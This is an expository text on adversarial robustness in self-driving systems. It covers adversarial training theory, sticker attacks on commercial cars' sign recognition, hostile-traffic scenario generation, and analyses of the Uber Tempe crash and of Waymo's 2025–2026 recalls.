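Unlike rain on a lens or a tilted lidar, which are accidents, an adversary deliberately looks for conditions in which a particular system fails. Researchers use the word "adversarial" for two kinds of search. In an adversarial attack on perception, someone alters the input so that the network misreads it, for example by putting stickers on a stop sign. In adversarial traffic, a program arranges the other road users, usually in simulation, so that the driving policy crashes the car, without interfering with the sensors. A car that misreads a sign needs a different repair from one that detects a van pulling out but still hits it.

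### Training on the worst case

The standard defense against altered inputs is adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss over the examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, write the adversarial version as

min over θ of E[ max over x′ of loss(θ, x′) ], with each value in x′ within ε of its value in x,

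where x is an input such as an image, x′ is an altered copy and E is the average over examples. For each example, the training program first searches for the small alteration that raises the network's loss the most. It then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered copy, which keeps its original label. The worst alteration changes as the network learns, so the program has to repeat the search throughout training.

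This method is data-centric because the altered copies are new training examples, and model-centric because the search for the maximum is part of the training objective. As with DAgger, the dataset depends on the network being trained. Only a fixed set of altered images, prepared in advance, is purely data-centric.

### More data or more parameters

Schmidt and colleagues trained a network this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small pictures. The network learned to classify its training images correctly even under attack, but on new images it got 87% right without an attack and 47% with one. It evidently had enough capacity to fit the training set, so the researchers suspected a shortage of data. They proved that such a shortage can occur in a simple setting.

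In that setting, each example is a list of d numbers from one of two classes. The classes are centered on points m and −m, where the numbers in m have a typical size of 1. Random noise of size σ, proportional to d^(1/4), spreads the examples around these centers. A single labeled example is enough to classify new ones with 1% error. Resisting alterations of up to ε per number takes about ε²√d examples, ignoring constant factors. No learning method can do this with far fewer, however large its network.

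A rough calculation explains the √d. Suppose the classifier averages n examples, after flipping the sign of those from the second class, and checks whether a new example points in the same direction. The true signal contributes about d to the score, but the average still contains an error of about σ/√n in each of its d values. These errors mostly cancel on ordinary inputs, but an attacker who shifts every input value by ε can make them add up, changing the score by about εdσ/√n. This change stays below d only if n is larger than ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d. For a fixed ε, an input with 100 times as many values therefore needs about ten times as many examples.

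How much extra data is needed depends on what the data look like. In a second setting, every value is either +1 or −1 before the attack, so a network that rounds each value can undo a small alteration and needs no extra examples. On MNIST, a set of nearly black-and-white handwritten digits, adding such a rounding step greatly reduced the data needed. This model-centric change took the place of extra data, but it would be of little use for the continuous shades in a road scene.

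Some of the extra examples can be unlabeled. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, point out that a network can learn to give the same answer for an image and its altered copy without knowing the right answer. That would suit driving companies, which have far more recordings than labels. But Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved that more data can also increase the loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs that adversarial training causes.

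The best-known theorem on the model-centric side comes from Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that a network's output can change per unit of change in its input. Suppose a network with p parameters fits n noisy examples of dimension d more closely than the noise should allow. Then, leaving out constants and logarithms,

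L ≥ √(nd/p).

A model with n parameters trained on n examples of dimension d has a Lipschitz constant L of at least about √d, so a small change to the input can change the output a lot. Keeping L near 1 takes about nd parameters.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions whereby a function that changes slowly has nearly the same value for almost all inputs. Any particular function of this kind therefore has only a tiny chance of matching n noisy labels, at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions, so for one of them to fit the labels, p has to be at least about nd/L². Rearranging this gives the formula above.

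The theorem assumes that the data distribution satisfies isoperimetry, the labels are noisy and the parameters are limited in size. Bubeck and Sellke show that the limit on parameter size is necessary for three-layer networks. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses the two-layer case, which they left open. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) relaxes the isoperimetry assumption, and *The Price of Robustness* (2026) studies classification instead of regression. A developer can also avoid the theorem's conclusion by stopping training before the network starts to fit the noise.

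Bubeck and Sellke estimate that a robust network for ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robustly trained networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. They call the estimate highly speculative, because nobody knows the effective dimension of photographs.

Schmidt and colleagues' theorem is an argument for collecting more data, and Bubeck and Sellke's is an argument for building a larger network. When both apply, collecting more data also increases the network size required, since twice as many examples require twice as many parameters for the same L. The theorems don't combine into a single formula because Schmidt and colleagues limit the change to each value, while Bubeck and Sellke measure the overall size of the change.

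Neither theorem is about driving. Both assume independent examples, whereas consecutive frames from a car are nearly identical. They apply to one answer at a time, so they leave out how errors compound in closed loop. They also cover only small changes to the input, which excludes large ones such as an overturned truck on an otherwise empty road.

### A contest on data alone

In 2022, Alibaba and Tsinghua University ran a competition in which teams could change the training images but not the networks. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe an entry that came third of 3,691 in the first stage and fourth of 50 in the second in *Exploiting the Potential of Datasets*. They replaced each of the 50,000 clean images in their CIFAR-10 training set with an altered one. One in five got an adversarial alteration, and the rest got natural corruptions such as snow or noise.

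The competition's score, an average over clean, attacked and corrupted images, rose from 63.3 to 85.2 in the second stage. The team also trained six networks on the original and the altered images. In five of them, accuracy under attack rose by 22 to 30 points, for example from 32.7% to 60.5%. The sixth, MobileNetV2, gained less than 4 points. It is a compact network designed for phones, so its small capacity may have limited the gain, although a single network is weak evidence for this. All six lost between 3 and 6 points on clean images.

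Zhong and colleagues write that their gains fall short of those from the best model-centric methods. They attribute this partly to the fixed size of the dataset and partly to having to resist attacks and corruptions together. They also computed the alterations once, in advance, instead of repeating the search during training, which probably limited the gains further.

### Altered signs and commercial cars

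Most attacks in the research literature target networks that the attacker can inspect. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether such attacks work on cars that people can buy. They recreated three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from the network, designed the stickers using publicly available networks, and drove four popular car models past the altered signs. Each car could recognize stop signs, a 25 mph speed limit sign or both. The tests covered 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, with three runs each.

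Only two of the 30 combinations succeeded, and both hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. In the original papers, the same attacks had fooled unfamiliar networks 52% of the time on average. Three failed runs can't rule out a fairly high success rate for any one combination, but the other 28 combinations failed in all 84 runs. But the cars drove at only 5 mph, which gave their cameras many more views of each sign than they would get at road speed.

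The team also found that some cars store detected signs in memory. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. To hide a sign from a car with such a memory, an attacker has to prevent detection the whole time the sign is detectable, whereas a fake sign needs to be detected only once.

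Hiding a sign can be much harder than faking one if the car remembers what it has detected. If a car gets ten independent chances to read a sign, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time has only a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of hiding it all ten times. A fake sign that fools the network 10% of the time has a 65% chance of fooling it at least once. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the success rates of some published hiding attacks to allow for memory, the rates fell from 50–90% to 6.6% or less.

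A memory of this kind is part of the software around the network, so adding one is neither data-centric nor model-centric. Memory also doesn't explain the results for these four cars, because the car that the attacks fooled had one and the only car without one resisted every attack. Wang and colleagues suggest memory only as one possible major factor. The manufacturers don't publish their networks or training data, so outsiders can't tell whether the network or the data made the other cars more resistant.

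### Searching for a robot's blind spots

Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, looked for weaknesses in a small rover that follows a taped track. Its controller is a convolutional network that turns each camera image into a speed and a turning rate. Their program adds patches of noise to the image, guided by an analysis of which parts of the image most affect the steering. It then repeatedly moves, resizes, adds or removes patches, keeping the versions that change the steering most for the fewest altered pixels. The same patches have to work across 51 images, chosen to represent the 16,048 in the dataset, so that they don't depend on a single view.

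In the simulator, a median of 70% of the resulting alterations made the rover leave the track, compared with 54% for an unguided search. Searching on one image at a time gave 50%, and using all 51 images without guidance gave 57.5%.

The team then tried 60 alterations on the real rover, once each. Half had made the simulated rover leave the track. When the simulator predicted a failure, the real rover failed about 95% of the time, but the simulator predicted only 67% of the real failures. These figures imply that about 14 of the 30 alterations that were harmless in simulation still made the real rover fail, so a pass in this simulator is poor evidence that the real rover will succeed. Sohail and colleagues did not retrain the controller, so their study does not show whether the discovered failures would help to repair it.

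### How programs find hostile traffic

Most experiments that do retrain a policy concern traffic. Programs usually start from a recorded scene and change the path of one other vehicle. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, write the search as

δ* = the δ that maximizes J(S, δ; π), provided that τ + δ is a valid path,

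where S is the recorded scene, τ is the other vehicle's recorded path, δ is the change to it, π is the policy under test and J is a score. In their method, a collision can earn up to 10 points, more if it happens early, and a near miss can earn up to 1. Paths with violent acceleration or spinning lose points. A valid path stays on the road and doesn't hit anything else along the way. Without such limits, a search can produce vehicles that make physically impossible turns to hit the car.

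Some programs follow the gradient of the score J, which shows how each small change to the path affects it. Others sample many plausible paths and pick a dangerous one. Nie and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a traffic model, one mainly for causing collisions and one mainly for realistic driving, then blended their parameters. Changing the proportions of the blend makes the traffic more or less aggressive without training another model.

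Adversarial training scenarios also need to be solvable, because a policy learns nothing useful from a crash that no driver could avoid. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, compute an escape path for each scene and use it as the training label. They discard a scene if no path clears the hostile vehicle by 4 meters after a one-second reaction time, which removed 15% of their attacks. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) also trains on solvable scenarios. Its policy crashed in 14.8% of ordinary scenarios, compared with 18.7% for a policy trained only on recorded traffic.

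### Before and after retraining

Nie and colleagues trained driving policies by reinforcement learning on 300 recorded scenes and tested them on 70 others. One policy trained only with recorded traffic. The others also faced hostile vehicles generated by SAGE (their own generator), the earlier generator CAT, or fixed rules. The table gives the share of test scenarios in which each policy collided. Most figures have a margin of 2 to 6 points.

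| Hostile traffic in training | Ordinary traffic | SAGE attacks | CAT attacks | Rule-based attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 44% | 45% | 46% |
| SAGE | 16% | 31% | 31% | 33% |
| CAT | 18% | 37% | 30% | 39% |
| Rule-based | 13% | 33% | 35% | 29% |

Training on any of the three kinds of hostile traffic made the policy safer, even in ordinary traffic and against generators it had not trained on. Training on CAT cut collisions by 16 points against CAT but by 7 against each of the other two generators. Rule-based training cut them by 17 points against its own attacks and by 11 against the others. Training with SAGE cut them by 13 to 15 points against all three, so that policy seems to have learned something more general than how to avoid SAGE's attacks.

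Some of the safety came from overly cautious driving. The policy with rule-based training had the fewest collisions in ordinary traffic, but it drove a third slower than the policy trained without hostile vehicles and completed 63% of the route on average, compared with 72%. The SAGE policy drove slightly faster and completed 77%. Nie and colleagues also made SAGE's attacks more frequent and more aggressive as training went on, so the schedule may have helped as much as the variety of attacks.

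The unseen attacks were fairly similar to the familiar ones, since all three generators change the path of another vehicle in the same simulator. A policy that copes with them might still fail when a child runs into the road. Even the best policy collided in about three in ten hostile scenarios. Some of those crashes may have been unavoidable, since Nie and colleagues did not require the scenarios to leave an escape path. These rates can't be read as crash rates on real roads, because nobody knows how often such traffic occurs there.

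### Weaknesses that belong to one planner

The policies in that experiment were trained by reinforcement learning. Seyam and colleagues instead retrained SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, two end-to-end planners that had learned by imitation from camera images. They tested them in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator that rebuilds real scenes and puts another vehicle on a collision course with the car. In about 96% of each planner's collisions, the planner had detected the other vehicle beforehand. Most of the failures therefore evidently arose in planning, though perception errors, such as a wrong estimate of the vehicle's speed, may still have contributed.

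Searching for attacks on such a planner normally requires generating new camera images for every candidate path, which is very slow. Seyam and colleagues avoided this by copying the network's planning layers and feeding the copy object positions through a small adapter. They searched for attacks on the copy and generated images only for the 50 scenes they kept. They then fine-tuned the real planner's planning layers on those scenes mixed with ordinary driving. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same planners on 50 scenes of other kinds.

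| Scenes added in fine-tuning | SparseDrive, collisions | DiffusionDrive, collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None (original planner) | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Recoveries, with no hostile vehicle | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Scripted hostile vehicles | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Attacks on the other planner | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Attacks on the same planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

This is a data-centric change with good controls, because the network's structure, the number of new scenes and the training method stayed the same. Performance on ordinary recorded driving hardly changed. The test scenes were not in the training data and their images came from a different kind of software, so the planners had not simply memorized the cases.

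SparseDrive kept 78% of its improvement when it trained on scenes designed to defeat DiffusionDrive, but DiffusionDrive kept only 37% when it trained on scenes designed to defeat SparseDrive. Labels also affected the results, since the escape paths for the scripted scenes in the table came from a different method. When Seyam and colleagues relabelled those scenes with their own method, DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell from 34.3% to 30.8%, the same rate it reached with scenes aimed at SparseDrive. With comparable labels, attacks on another planner were therefore no more useful to DiffusionDrive than simple scripted scenes.

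In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) found an even larger difference between planners. They added the same 100 hostile scenes to the training of SparseDrive and UniAD, an older end-to-end planner, and ran each 2,000 times in NeuroNCAP. SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 52.7% to 28.2%, but UniAD's fell only from 66.7% to 65.2%. In open loop, UniAD had seemed to learn the escapes very well, since its error on new hostile scenes fell from 16.8 to 2.0 meters. The original SparseDrive collided almost twice as often here as in Seyam and colleagues' tests, so the set-ups must differ, and the rates can be compared only within each study.

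Theocharous and colleagues hypothesize that the difference arises because SparseDrive chooses from a fixed list of 18 typical paths, to which they added nine evasive ones, whereas UniAD has no such list to extend. The longer list alone made SparseDrive worse, with collisions in 57.0% of runs, so the gain required the new training data. The researchers did not train SparseDrive on the hostile scenes with its original list, so it is unclear whether the data alone would have been enough.

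The improvement came with worse open-loop accuracy on ordinary driving, where SparseDrive's error at three seconds rose from 0.95 to 1.62 meters. Its closed-loop performance peaked after the second of five passes through the training data and then declined, which suggests that the planner was starting to overfit the training scenes.

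## Failures on public roads: Uber in Tempe and Waymo's recalls

After a failure on a public road, outsiders seldom know what the company changed, because companies publish little about their networks, training data or repairs. The best-documented exception is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018, when a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's recordings to reconstruct what its software did in the last seconds before the crash. Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026 are less well documented, but they cover more kinds of failure, and in two cases similar failures continued after the repair.

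### The last six seconds in Tempe

The car was a modified Volvo with lidar, radar and cameras, and it ran a modular system on a route Uber had mapped in advance. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was traveling at 44 mph on a dry, lit road when its radar detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before impact. The system reported no sensor failures. The table shows how the software classified her from then on and where it predicted she would go.

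| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary and along the next lane by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
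| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its class. For example, a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally got the goal of continuing along that lane. Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions. It then had only one position for her, so it usually treated her as stationary, although several in a row would have shown that she was moving sideways toward the car's lane. When a class lasted a little longer, the software used the goal for that class and predicted that she would continue along the neighboring lane.

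Even if Uber's software had classified the pedestrian correctly, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road, because it assigned goals to pedestrians only near crosswalks, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. The software could still have predicted a crossing from her speed and direction if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

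At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds she had walked too far for that, and avoiding her would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use. In such an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second to check the hazard and give the operator time to take over. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent maneuvers. After the delay, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, because Uber allowed hard braking only if it would prevent a collision altogether. The car hit her at 39 mph.

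The one-second delay probably mattered less than it seems. Uber capped the car's deceleration at 7 m/s² and let it build up by no more than 5 m/s² per second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. Based on the speeds the NTSB lists, the car was about 22 meters from the woman when the delay began. If it had started braking immediately within those limits, it would still have hit her at roughly 35 mph. With the faster build-up that Uber adopted after the crash, 20 m/s² per second, it would have hit her at about 23 mph.

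At 2.6 seconds before impact, however, the car was still about 50 meters away and needed only about 42 meters to stop, even with the slow build-up of braking. A correct path prediction at that moment could have prevented the crash without any change to the braking rules.

### Which causes lay in the data

More training examples could plausibly have made the classification more stable. A person walking beside a bicycle looks partly like a pedestrian and partly like a cyclist, and Uber may have had few recordings of one at night. The NTSB's automation report doesn't describe how Uber trained the classifier, so this is a guess. If the software had recognized her early and kept the same classification, it would have retained her position history, and its prediction might well have been good enough.

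Even then, the next object that was hard to classify would have triggered the same rule. Discarding the history was a fault in how one module passed information to another, and no number of examples would have fixed it. The missing goal for jaywalkers was also a design decision. The braking delay is a mixed case. Uber chose it as a policy, but did so because perception raised false alarms, which better data might have reduced.

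Other causes lay outside the data and the model. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's weak safety culture. The company had reduced the crew from two operators to one and rarely checked the recordings of what operators were doing. Uber also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies.

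After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, drop the one-second delay, and brake hard even if that would only make a collision less severe. When Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version, the software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, at 88 meters, and started braking more than four seconds before it. Keeping earlier positions cannot explain the correct classification, so Uber must have improved perception as well, in ways the NTSB's report does not describe. Because the replay tested all these changes together, it can't show which one would have saved her.

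Uber also told investigators that removing the delay had not produced more false alarms. But by then Uber was testing at no more than 25 mph. At that speed the car can stop in about a third of the distance, so it has more time to confirm a hazard before it must brake.

### Stopping for a school bus, then driving on

Drivers in the US generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly failed to stay stopped. Atlanta's school district reported six cases between May and November 11, 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The Austin district had counted 19 by early December. In one of those, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to the district's letter, as reported in NPR's *Waymo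 will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation on October 17.

Waymo updated its software in November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company describes a conflict between two parts of its system. One keeps the car from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. The other predicts what other road users intend to do. Waymo had changed the prediction method in a release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car stopped for a school bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on.

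Waymo doesn't say whether the new method involved different data, a different network or both. It may well have predicted more accurately on average. A test of the prediction module alone would probably have missed the fault, which appeared only when the software applied an older rule to the new predictions. Waymo fixed it by reordering the priorities so that staying stopped for the bus comes first. As far as the filing describes it, the fix changed neither the data nor a network.

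This fault can't have caused every violation. Waymo links it to 12 citations, the earliest on September 25, but Atlanta's count of violations starts in May and Austin's in August. Waymo's engineers found the fault while studying "increased rates" of cars passing school buses, so some cars must have been passing them before the increase.

### After the repair

Five of Austin's first 19 violations came after a November 5 letter in which Waymo assured the district that updates were in place, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. By mid-January the total was 24, so there were 14 violations in the roughly eleven weeks of school before the letter and ten in the ten weeks after it, which included holidays. Some of those ten may have involved cars still waiting for the update, which reached the last of the fleet on November 17. Even so, it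 is hard to see an improvement in these numbers.

Waymo still claimed a "material improvement" in a statement quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Both accounts could be right if the cars were meeting more buses. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that Waymo's safety chief spoke of thousands of school bus encounters a week nationwide, but calculating a rate for Austin would require the number of encounters there in each period.

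An assistant chief of the district's police made a different comparison, saying that about 98% of the people cited for passing a bus in the first semester did not get a second citation. The comparison is a little unfair to Waymo because a fleet meets far more buses than one private driver does. But the same software drives every Waymo in the city, so a fault that would be limited to one human driver recurs in every car until the company repairs it.

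In the same statement to FOX 7, Waymo said it had worked with the district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions." A photograph in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) shows the company testing its software on the district's buses in December. Three of the later violations, on December 11, 13 and 19, may have come before or after that session, but the one on January 12 came after it.

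The NTSB investigated that case, and its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), doesn't fit the recall's explanation. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistant, a person who advises cars from a distance, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No," and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

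The immediate cause was therefore a human mistake, since the software stopped the car and it moved only after a person gave a wrong answer. But the need for human input suggests that the perception system had low confidence about the lights. More recordings of light patterns could help with that, but they would not fix a rule that ranks priorities in the wrong order, so the December session and the November update addressed different faults.

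The NTSB later began investigating another Austin violation, from March 25, 2026 (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*, 2026). On November 6, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether their recall had worked. Most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished updating the cars, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

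Most of the Waymo school bus incidents that NHTSA counted came after the repair, which shows that the problem persisted but not that the repair was useless. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, and much more time has passed since then. NHTSA has also withheld the total number of incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate a rate.

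Waymo's months without a citation are encouraging, though they include the summer vacation. How many encounters without a violation it would take to prove a repair is a separate statistical question. Citations also depend on someone recording the violation. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman argues that many more cases probably go unseen where buses have no cameras.

None of the violations in the recall led to a collision, and Waymo's overall safety record is strong. The company reports that its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers in the same cities. NPR notes that two independent analyses support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer. But crash rates are a poor measure of behavior around school buses, because a car can illegally pass many stopped buses before a child steps into its path.

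This history doesn't settle whether the data-centric view is right. Waymo had over 100 million miles of driverless operation and thousands of bus encounters a week, and it collected data specially, but its cars still passed buses. Those failures would count against the view only if they persisted after Waymo had trained the same network on suitable new data. Nobody outside the company knows whether the December recordings went into training, who labeled them, when the retrained software reached the cars or what else changed with it. The lack of citations since March could therefore reflect the new data, further rule changes or better instructions for remote assistants.

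### Floods, construction zones and hand signals

Four more recalls followed in 2026. Waymo's descriptions can be used to roughly separate perception failures from cases where the cars had correct information but acted wrongly on it.

| Recall | Perception | Decision | Limits on driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | No fault described | Drove on to clear the way | None in the filing |
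| Flooded roads, May 2026 | Car detected the water | Slowed but did not stop | Risky places and weather, from the same day |
| Freeway construction, June 2026 | Missed ramp-closure signs and some construction zones | Gave other hazards priority | No freeway driving until June 25 |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | Unclear | Entered closed lanes and kept driving | No freeway driving |
| Police hand signals, November 2026 | Lost sight of the officer | Drove on | None reported |

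The flood case is the clearest failure of decision-making. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. The company acknowledges in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. More training images of floods might improve estimates of water depth, which a camera can hardly see, but they wouldn't determine how high the probability of impassable water must be before the car stops on a fast road, where stopping is also dangerous.

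Freeway construction zones involved both kinds of fault. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs that the software had not recognized. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says this happened because the software prioritized avoiding other hazards, did not recognize the zone, or both. One passenger told CBS News, in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, that his car sped up among the signs and flashing lights.

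Like the cause, the remedy had several parts. The software now recognizes construction zones better, ranks them above other freeway hazards and slows the vehicle when it may be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and enabled remote assistants to help more.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were still involved in eleven more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9, all without a collision. Another car tried to get past a rolling roadblock, in which a police car weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, admits that his first rolling roadblock confused him, but he used common sense and slowed down. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company then suspended freeway driving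 nationwide. The resulting recall covers 4,488 vehicles and has no final remedy yet.

The hand-signal recall began with a crash on May 8. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), the car stopped when an officer directed it to. Cross traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle coming out from behind an obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* also reports that the officer was temporarily obstructed from view. Waymo completed an update on November 6.

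This case resembles the Tempe crash more than the other Waymo cases do, because in both the car received the information it needed and then acted without it. Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions, and Waymo's apparently stopped giving weight to an instruction once the person who gave it was out of view. Training on more pictures of police officers would not help when a truck blocks the view of the officer. The software needs some form of memory, like the one Wang and colleagues found in cars that still registered a hidden traffic sign. A network with a memory could learn from examples how long an instruction stays valid, or engineers could write a rule for it.

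In some failures, perception has little room to improve. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. By Waymo's account, the system detected the child immediately and slowed the car from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. Waymo estimates from its own model that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at 14 mph. Federal investigators are examining how the car should behave near a school at drop-off time, including its speed before the child appeared. A policy trained by imitation would learn to slow down near a school at that time only if the drivers in its training data did.

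The quickest remedies changed the operating domain, which requires no new data or network. On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict driving near possible floods. It restricted freeway driving three times, in April, May and November. The school bus recall filing lists no such limit, although Austin's school district repeatedly asked Waymo to stop operating while children were traveling to and from school.

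These restrictions protect people while engineers work, but they also limit what Waymo can learn from its fleet. Cars that stay off freeways and away from floods record no new examples of either, so Waymo has to get those examples from human drivers, closed tracks or simulation.

### Turning logs into training data

A fleet's recordings are useful only if someone finds the failures in them. Uber's test operators could tag an event on a tablet with one or two taps, and the NTSB's automation report gives a stopped school bus as an example. Waymo had no one in the car to do this. Its field monitoring flagged a drive on September 22, 2025, that had not led to a citation, in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. Engineers studied similar events in October, found the clash between prediction and priority, and began releasing new software on November 5, about six weeks after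 the first known event.

When the remedy is retraining, as in Tesla's data engine, the developers also have to work out what the failures have in common. Sorting them by hand doesn't scale to a large fleet. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, automated it in four steps:

1. **Thinning.** Starting from the moment of failure, the program moves backward and forward through the video and keeps a frame only if it differs enough from the last one kept. This leaves the events before and after the failure without hundreds of near-identical images.
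2. **Explaining.** A vision-language model describes the scene and proposes a cause.
3. **Grouping.** A language model sorts all the explanations into types of failure, without a list to start from. It does this several times with differently worded instructions and then merges the results.
4. **Assigning.** The language model matches each failure to the types and sets aside those that fit none, since they may be something new.

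Gupta and colleagues tested whether this helps mainly on a simulated robot that navigates offices with a convolutional network. The method identified types of collision, such as those involving thin protruding objects, blank walls and misjudged narrow gaps. They then collected 40,000 more training samples in places with those features and trained the policy further, which reduced the failure rate from 46% to 18%. The same number of samples spread evenly over the building reduced it only to 34%.

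The amount of new data was equal, so the difference comes from choosing it well. This agrees with the Li Auto result, in which a few hours of a rare maneuver improved performance more than a general increase in driving data would suggest. The gain may look somewhat larger than it is, because the paper reports the improvement in previously failure-prone conditions, where the targeted samples came from. The paper also doesn't report repeated training runs. Earlier researchers had identified several of the same failure types by hand, so an experienced engineer might have chosen much the same places to sample.

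The method did less well at explaining individual failures on real robots. On 100 simulated recordings of kitchen tasks, another language model judged that 76% of the explanations matched those of human experts. On 30 recordings of a real robot arm, the figure was 57%. A wrong explanation can lead a team to collect the wrong data, although grouping many failures should reduce the effect of occasional errors.

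For driving, Gupta and colleagues used 1,500 dashcam videos of crashes and near misses by human drivers, because no company has released a suitable collection of failures by automated cars. The resulting types, such as rear-end collisions and unsafe lane changes, closely matched a US government classification. They also gave the types to a vision-language model that checked new videos for signs of danger. On videos from a different collection, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed dangers and false alarms, rose from 69.6 to 77.9. Its warnings came an average of 0.61 seconds ahead, in which time a car at 45 mph travels about 12 meters. That is too late to stop the car but could reduce the force of a crash.

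A dashcam video doesn't show what the car's software was computing. In the Tempe crash, the car's logs show that it had tracked the pedestrian for over five seconds, but from video alone the crash looks like a failure to see her in the dark, which would suggest collecting more data on pedestrians at night. Similarly, Waymo found that the fault behind its cars passing school buses was in its ranking of priorities, but videos alone would suggest a shortage of school buses in the training data. In the kitchen tests, the model also received the robot's planned actions, which helped it tell a bad plan from a good plan carried out badly. Driving companies can go further and include their cars' classifications, predicted paths and messages to remote assistants.

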